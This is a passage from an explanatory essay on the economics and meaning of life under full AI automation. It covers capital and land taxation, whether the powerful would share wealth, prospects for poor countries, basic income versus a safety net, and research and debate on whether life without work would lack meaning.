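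Sharing wealth by taxing capital may be difficult, because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its tax, she might put all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 per cent return, it would take around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one, while at a 100 per cent return it would take no more than a year. Factories that don't need local workers could also go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a progressive tax on capital, though they call the hope of lasting agreement tenuous.

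Owners can't move land abroad to avoid tax, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to research that Trammell and Patel cite. They conclude that taxing this income could not keep inequality within bounds. It could still help fund a basic minimum. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 5 per cent of an economy ten times larger would be about $15 trillion, or some $55,000 for every adult. To pay that much, the government would have to take nearly all the income from land and minerals, and the American share might differ from the world's. But paying everyone a comfortable minimum would require far less tax than paying them $150,000 each, and much less international cooperation.

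### Would those in power share the money?

Barnett and colleagues cite Qatar to show that a small group can live well on the work of others. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce, and most government benefits go only to citizens, who receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. They suggest that full automation would put humanity in the citizens' position, with machines doing the migrants' work.

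Qatar shows that a state can support people generously without needing their labour. But much of the money comes from natural gas, which the state owns, whereas private companies own most of the AI industry. A country would resemble Qatar more closely if its government owned the machines or taxed them heavily. Qatar's migrants are also a warning, because they live and work amid the wealth but have little claim on it. Legal status separates them from the citizens, and their usefulness to the economy has not changed that.

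The founders' historical evidence is stronger. They write that public social spending in developed countries rose from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. That share wouldn't have to keep rising, since the same share of a GDP ten times larger is ten times as much money. But governments expanded social programmes when they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers could strike, and some scholars think this economic power won them the vote. Full automation would end the conditions the trend arose under.

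Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich have less power to block redistribution than people think. Campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, they write, and if wealthy people could coordinate, they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago. This is good evidence that the rich don't control everything, but weaker evidence about taxes on capital, which matter most here. Trammell and Patel cite research showing that governments in most rich countries, and worldwide, tax capital income at lower effective rates than wages. They think the main reason is that capital can move abroad. Owners who can invest elsewhere can therefore keep their taxes low without winning an election.

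Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard, and that reason would disappear. They are less sure that democracy would last, since a ruler with a robot army could put down a revolt without popular support. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. A reader objects in a comment beneath the essay that this would give states a reason to want fewer people at liberty.

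How quickly jobs disappeared could matter too. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would become a national emergency. Governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how fast they can spend in an emergency, he said. He was more worried about a gradual decline, in which people keep finding work but at lower pay. American telephone operators went through this between 1920 and 1940, as automatic exchanges gradually replaced them. Such a decline could go on for years without creating the pressure for a large new programme.

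### Outside the rich democracies

The founders' reassurance about starvation does not extend to most people, because most people don't live in a high-income democracy. An Indian or Nigerian voter can't vote for a share of American tax revenue. Trammell and Patel write that for about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machinery and know-how for their underused workers to use. Full automation would remove the advantage of having those workers. National incomes per head would then depend roughly on how much capital each country already had.

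Oil and minerals would help some countries, but probably not enough, because natural resources earn such a small share of the world's income. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's. Families who farm their own land could keep feeding themselves, much like the residents of Restrepo's zone, but a solar company might outbid a family that rents its fields.

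Patel asked Imas and Trammell what such countries should do now. Trammell recommended buying shares in the world's companies, either through a state fund or by subsidising citizens to invest. Paying each of Nigeria's roughly 230 million people $1,000 a year would take a fund of about $460 billion at a 50 per cent return, or $4.6 trillion at 5 per cent. Even the smaller fund is worth more than the country produces in a year. Imas said countries could also gain from using AI, as they do from using electricity, if freely available models stay only months behind the best ones. Nigerians would then have cheap, capable machines, but they would still need land, energy and something to sell.

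### A safety net or a basic income?

In a series of posts in 2014, Andreessen called for "a vigorous social safety net" so that people who lost their jobs to technology could still provide for their families, and he said economic growth would make it easy to pay for. By 2023, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". In the same manifesto, he accepted welfare for some and saw no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable".

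These views are compatible as long as most people can earn a living and fund a safety net for those who can't. If AI crashed wages, as he imagines in his 2025 post, almost anyone without capital would be vulnerable, and a safety net that covered them all would amount to a basic income. He would have to accept the payments he compares to farming, or leave people to live on wages that may not cover the rent. Mechanize's founders have already chosen the payments, since a state pension that starts at 18 is effectively a basic income for adults.

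Even generous payments would leave people dependent on the state, which is Andreessen's worry. Imas, who does not oppose redistribution, told Patel that if people live on a government cheque, "it really matters who's in power", because a new government could stop it. He said that giving people shares, an idea he calls universal basic capital, would avoid that dependence, but the shares would be slow to pay off and someone would have to decide which companies to include. He expects a combination of policies. Trammell proposed to Patel that the government buy the shares with the proceeds of a broad tax. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

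## How do they answer the worry that life without work would lack meaning?

If the government pays everyone enough to live on, a bus driver who loses her job to software can still cover her rent, but she loses her colleagues at the depot, a reason to get up at six, and passengers who rely on her. Economists use the term "work amenities" for what a job provides besides pay, such as structure, company, status and purpose. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier quotes a Las Vegas bartender who lost work when the casinos closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The bartender wanted a job rather than benefits and told a reporter, "We want to feel useful."

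Some of the non-financial benefits of work are easier to replace than others. A choir can give a former bus driver company and somewhere to be on Tuesday evenings, but making her feel needed is harder if machines can do everything people need.

### What would people do all day?

Andreessen gave his fullest answer in a thought experiment he posted on Twitter in 2014. In it, robots supply everyone with free housing, energy, health care, food and transport, and no jobs remain in those fields. People live better than kings and popes once did. They turn to culture, science, philosophy, exploration and adventure, along with "new forms of status seeking". He imagined as many as 10 billion people living like this and thought the danger was getting there too slowly. He asked critics who might call this a utopian fantasy what long-term state they would prefer.

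The question is fair, since few people want to preserve drudgery for its own sake, but the experiment abolishes only the jobs that meet material needs. Its scientists and artists still have work that others want from them, whereas under full automation machines would do that work more cheaply too. In the same series of posts, Andreessen recalled an economist friend's remark that most people are like horses, with only their manual labour to offer. He replied that he didn't believe it and didn't want to live in a world where it was true, but full automation would put everyone in roughly the horses' position.

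In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen answers that abundance makes people freer. He concedes that machines take away some choices, but he says abundance gives back more, because it "opens the space for religion, for politics" and for different ways of living. He leaves each person to decide what to do with that freedom.

Mechanize's founders compare adult work to child labour. In traditional farming societies, Barnett and colleagues write, children began helping as young as five because their families could not afford to let them play. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, governments outlawed child labour, and people came to see childhood as a time for education and play. The founders expect a similar change in attitudes to adult work, which future laws may treat as "superfluous or even inhumane". Adults could then study, travel, socialise, play games and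 solve puzzles.

The comparison with children shows that a society can stop expecting a large group of people to work and come to regard the change as humane. But school prepares children for a life in which others will rely on them, and adults organise their days. A 45-year-old without a job has no such preparation to do and no one to organise their time.

At Davos in January 2026, Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, asked Elon Musk how people would have a purpose once there were more robots than humans. "Nothing's perfect," replied Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said we can't have both work that has to be done and abundance for all. That may be true, but he treats abundance as worth the loss of necessary work and doesn't explain how people would cope with that loss.

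Musk has compared optional work to growing vegetables in the back garden, which some people do because they like it (Fortune, 2026). In September he recommended a broad education so that people will know what to ask the robots for (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). But he had earlier predicted at Davos that robots would make so much that people would run out of things to ask for, in which case this skill would stop mattering too.

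Musk also has not settled on whether jobs will disappear. *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (Robertson, 2026) discusses his claim that within ten years machines will do every job much better than any human. At a White House event the following month, he said AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla says Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036 will hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). His condition is about who gets the wealth, and a country could meet it while many of its people still felt they had nothing worth doing.

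### Useful, productive and proud

Andreessen's manifesto also contains a much more critical view of leisure. In the passage that rejects a basic income, he writes that man was meant "to be useful, to be productive, to be proud". Later he names as an enemy Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, a comfortable creature who no longer wants anything great and says he has discovered happiness. Rather like Musk's gardener, the Last Man in the lines Andreessen quotes still works, "for work is a pastime", but he takes care not to let it hurt him.

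Andreessen can defend part of this. The Last Man's failing is that he avoids difficulty, and people without jobs can still seek it out, for example by spending ten years learning the cello. The manifesto also praises motives that don't require a wage, such as the satisfaction of building something new and the camaraderie of a team. So people who were free to strive could still be proud, and productive in a sense.

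Usefulness is harder to preserve because it depends on other people. A cellist is useful to her neighbours if her playing makes them better off. If a machine can play as well for almost nothing, they may still want to hear her because she is their friend. But Andreessen repeats the economist David Friedman's claim that people do things for each other only out of love, money or force, and adds that "love doesn't scale". If wages vanish and nobody uses force, love is the only motive left. By his own reasoning, most people could then be useful only to a small number of others.

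He also says the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" into peaceful, productive activity. Under full automation, markets would no longer employ these people, and abundance would give them plenty of free time. By that reasoning, the extra room for religion and politics that he lists as a benefit also looks like a risk.

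If Andreessen is right that AI will not end human work, people can have both abundance and jobs, and the worry about meaning does not arise. If he is wrong, he can't fall back on the world of leisure he described in his 2014 posts without giving up his claim that people are meant to be useful.

### A defence of useless pursuits

In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but argues that the system they work in is bad and getting worse. He says employers have too much power over their staff, jobs are insecure, and people spend much of their lives proving that they are employable. No one can fix this by opting out, he argues, because a person without a job risks poverty and contempt.

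Danaher then raises a difficulty for his own side. Automation powerful enough to end paid work would probably also take over the activities people hope to pursue instead, such as science or helping others, or make them so easy that success meant little. People could enhance themselves to keep up with the machines, as Verdon hopes, but Danaher thinks that's a gamble and might draw them back into the working life he wants them to escape.

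Danaher recommends games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use a club. Danaher adds that a game serves no higher purpose, although the skills and friendships people develop in it are real. Many crafts are nearly games by this definition. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, but a master smith can find deep satisfaction in doing it well. Danaher thinks the smith may do it better without customers, because the need to sell tempts people to cut corners.

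The obvious objection is that a life spent on games is lesser because it leaves relieving suffering and seeking knowledge to machines. Danaher replies that people may have a duty to let machines take over. If self-driving cars are safer, a man who insists on driving endangers others for his own satisfaction. This is a good reason to stop driving, but it won't console someone who liked being the family's driver. Games can meet a little of the need to feel needed, since a tennis player needs an opponent, but they can't give her the experience of doing something that matters outside the game.

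### Keep the jobs, or replace what they provide?

How much meaning people would lose without work depends on how closely the two are linked. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind (2023) finds the link much looser than many economists assume. When researchers asked adults in 17 advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, 25 per cent mentioned their job or career. In Britain, almost 40 per cent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Attitudes have also changed over time. Aristotle thought the life of a tradesman was ignoble, and Thebes barred people from public office if they had been in trade within the previous ten years.

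The Greek example has limits, though. Citizens who looked down on trade managed without paid work, but they still had to govern and defend their cities, and other people depended on them to do it.

Susskind points out that this disagreement leads people to favor different policies. Someone who thinks work is an irreplaceable source of meaning will want the state to guarantee everyone a job, while someone who thinks people can find meaning elsewhere will prefer a basic income.

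Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, approach the choice with a model in which a person's well-being is

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ) + x(αℓ).

The first term is the benefit of consuming c, beyond the minimum c₀ she needs to survive. The second is the benefit of leisure, where ℓ is the share of her time she spends at work. The third is the benefit of work amenities, where α is how many she gets from each hour of work.

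Now suppose machines have made her labour worthless. Her first hour of work takes away leisure worth v′(1) and brings amenities worth αx′(0). If the amenities are worth more, she should keep working however rich society becomes. For example, if she values an hour of leisure at $5 and an hour of company at work at $8, she gains $3 by going in even if she produces nothing.

In the model, replacing wages would also satisfy some people and not others. Suppose two workers each earn $40,000 a year. One is bored and would quit for $30,000 a year, while the other loves her job and would want $60,000. Replacing their jobs with a basic income of $40,000 would leave the first better off and the second worse off. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that most people resemble the first worker, citing a Gallup finding that about 65 per cent of American employees do not feel engaged at work. But Collier cites Pew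 surveys in which about 85 per cent of Americans are at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs. People can be unenthusiastic about their tasks and still value their colleagues' company, so low engagement is a poor guide to how much money they would accept to leave.

Korinek and Juelfs favour an unconditional basic income, which would let people who enjoy work continue. They see a case for subsidising jobs when people benefit from each other's presence at work, because an employer who automates a job ignores what the remaining colleagues lose. They also see a case for it when people misjudge their own interests, as when someone quits and becomes lonely. But they doubt that a society could agree on which of these benefits to count. They suspect that, in the long run, it would do better to create new customs and institutions that provide company, identity and purpose.

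Their model treats amenities as separate from productivity, which makes sense for routine and company but less sense for the feeling of being needed. The state could pay a bus driver to sit in a bus that drives itself. She would get back her colleagues and her early start, but she would know that the passengers could manage without her. For her, α would fall as the machines improved. A subsidised job might therefore preserve every amenity except the feeling of being needed, which is the hardest to get elsewhere.

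### What happens to people who stop working

The classic study of life without jobs is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had no one with a job. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the villagers and published their findings in 1933. As Susskind recounts, people had far more free time but did less. They borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and the men walked more slowly.

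The villagers were also poor, which could explain some of their apathy. But many later studies find that unemployment reduces well-being substantially even after accounting for lost income. Susskind cautions that much research in this field relies on simple correlations and unrepresentative samples.

Retirement makes people happier on average, according to research that Korinek and Juelfs cite. They think this is partly because retired people feel they have earned their rest, and partly because society has customs and institutions for them. This is the best evidence for the Mechanize founders' hope that attitudes can change. It is weaker support for their suggestion of a state pension from the age of 18, since 18-year-olds haven't spent decades working.

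Lotteries let researchers study the effect of money won by chance. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who won less or nothing. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect had not faded after more than a decade, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But most of the large winners had kept working. Cesarini and other colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by only about $1 for every $100 won.

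In an American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement didn't last. Danaher cites earlier basic-income experiments as evidence that recipients don't become idle.

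These studies suggest that extra money doesn't ruin most people's lives, and that losing a job against one's will is bad for them. None was done in a society where nobody needs anyone's work. Marienthal's men lived in a country that expected men to have jobs, and the Americans knew their payments would end. Even the pensioners lived among people who worked. Susskind argues that findings from a society built around work may not apply to one without it, for better or worse. There would be less shame in having no job if nobody had one. But a grandmother who minds children while their parents are at work would lose that role if the parents had no jobs.

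### Communities without careers

Collier addresses the question more directly by looking at groups who did not build their lives around a career. Her first example is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, which had great wealth, leisure and the plays of Molière. The memoirs of the duc de Saint-Simon suggest that courtiers went to the theatre mainly to see who else was there. Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes over rank, including whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in the presence of dukes.

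Her second example comes from Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in a Midwestern American city. Most had no paid job and spent much of their time raising money for charities and the arts. Most enjoyed it, but about a third did not and carried on because people like them were supposed to. One woman let slip that she got her satisfaction from the "illusion of being useful".

The third is the West End of Boston, a working-class Italian American neighbourhood where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. The men had jobs but took little interest in them. They spent their evenings with relatives and childhood friends, and Gans found their social life warm and close. The community was also strict. Other boys might bully a boy who did well at school or wanted an office job, and neighbours distrusted outsiders.

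Collier concludes from these cases that people don't need work to have a meaningful life, but they do need others' respect. A job lets them earn respect through what they do. Without one, they depend more on their family and social circle for it, so they put a lot of effort into defending their place and keeping others in line. If she is right, the "new forms of status seeking" in Andreessen's utopia could take up more of people's time than the art and science. Abundance wouldn't help much, because one person can rise in rank only if another falls.

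The cases are suggestive but not conclusive. Courtiers competed for the king's favour partly because he handed out land and offices, and a guaranteed income would remove some of that pressure. The Midwestern women lived among people with careers, which no one would do in a world without work. Collier notes that the most ambitious West Enders had already moved away, so those who stayed may have been unusually conformist.

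The West End also shows that a close community can be politically weak. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, its residents repeatedly failed to organise against the plan, partly because they mistrusted anyone who tried to lead them. The same weakness would be dangerous for people who relied on the state for their income.
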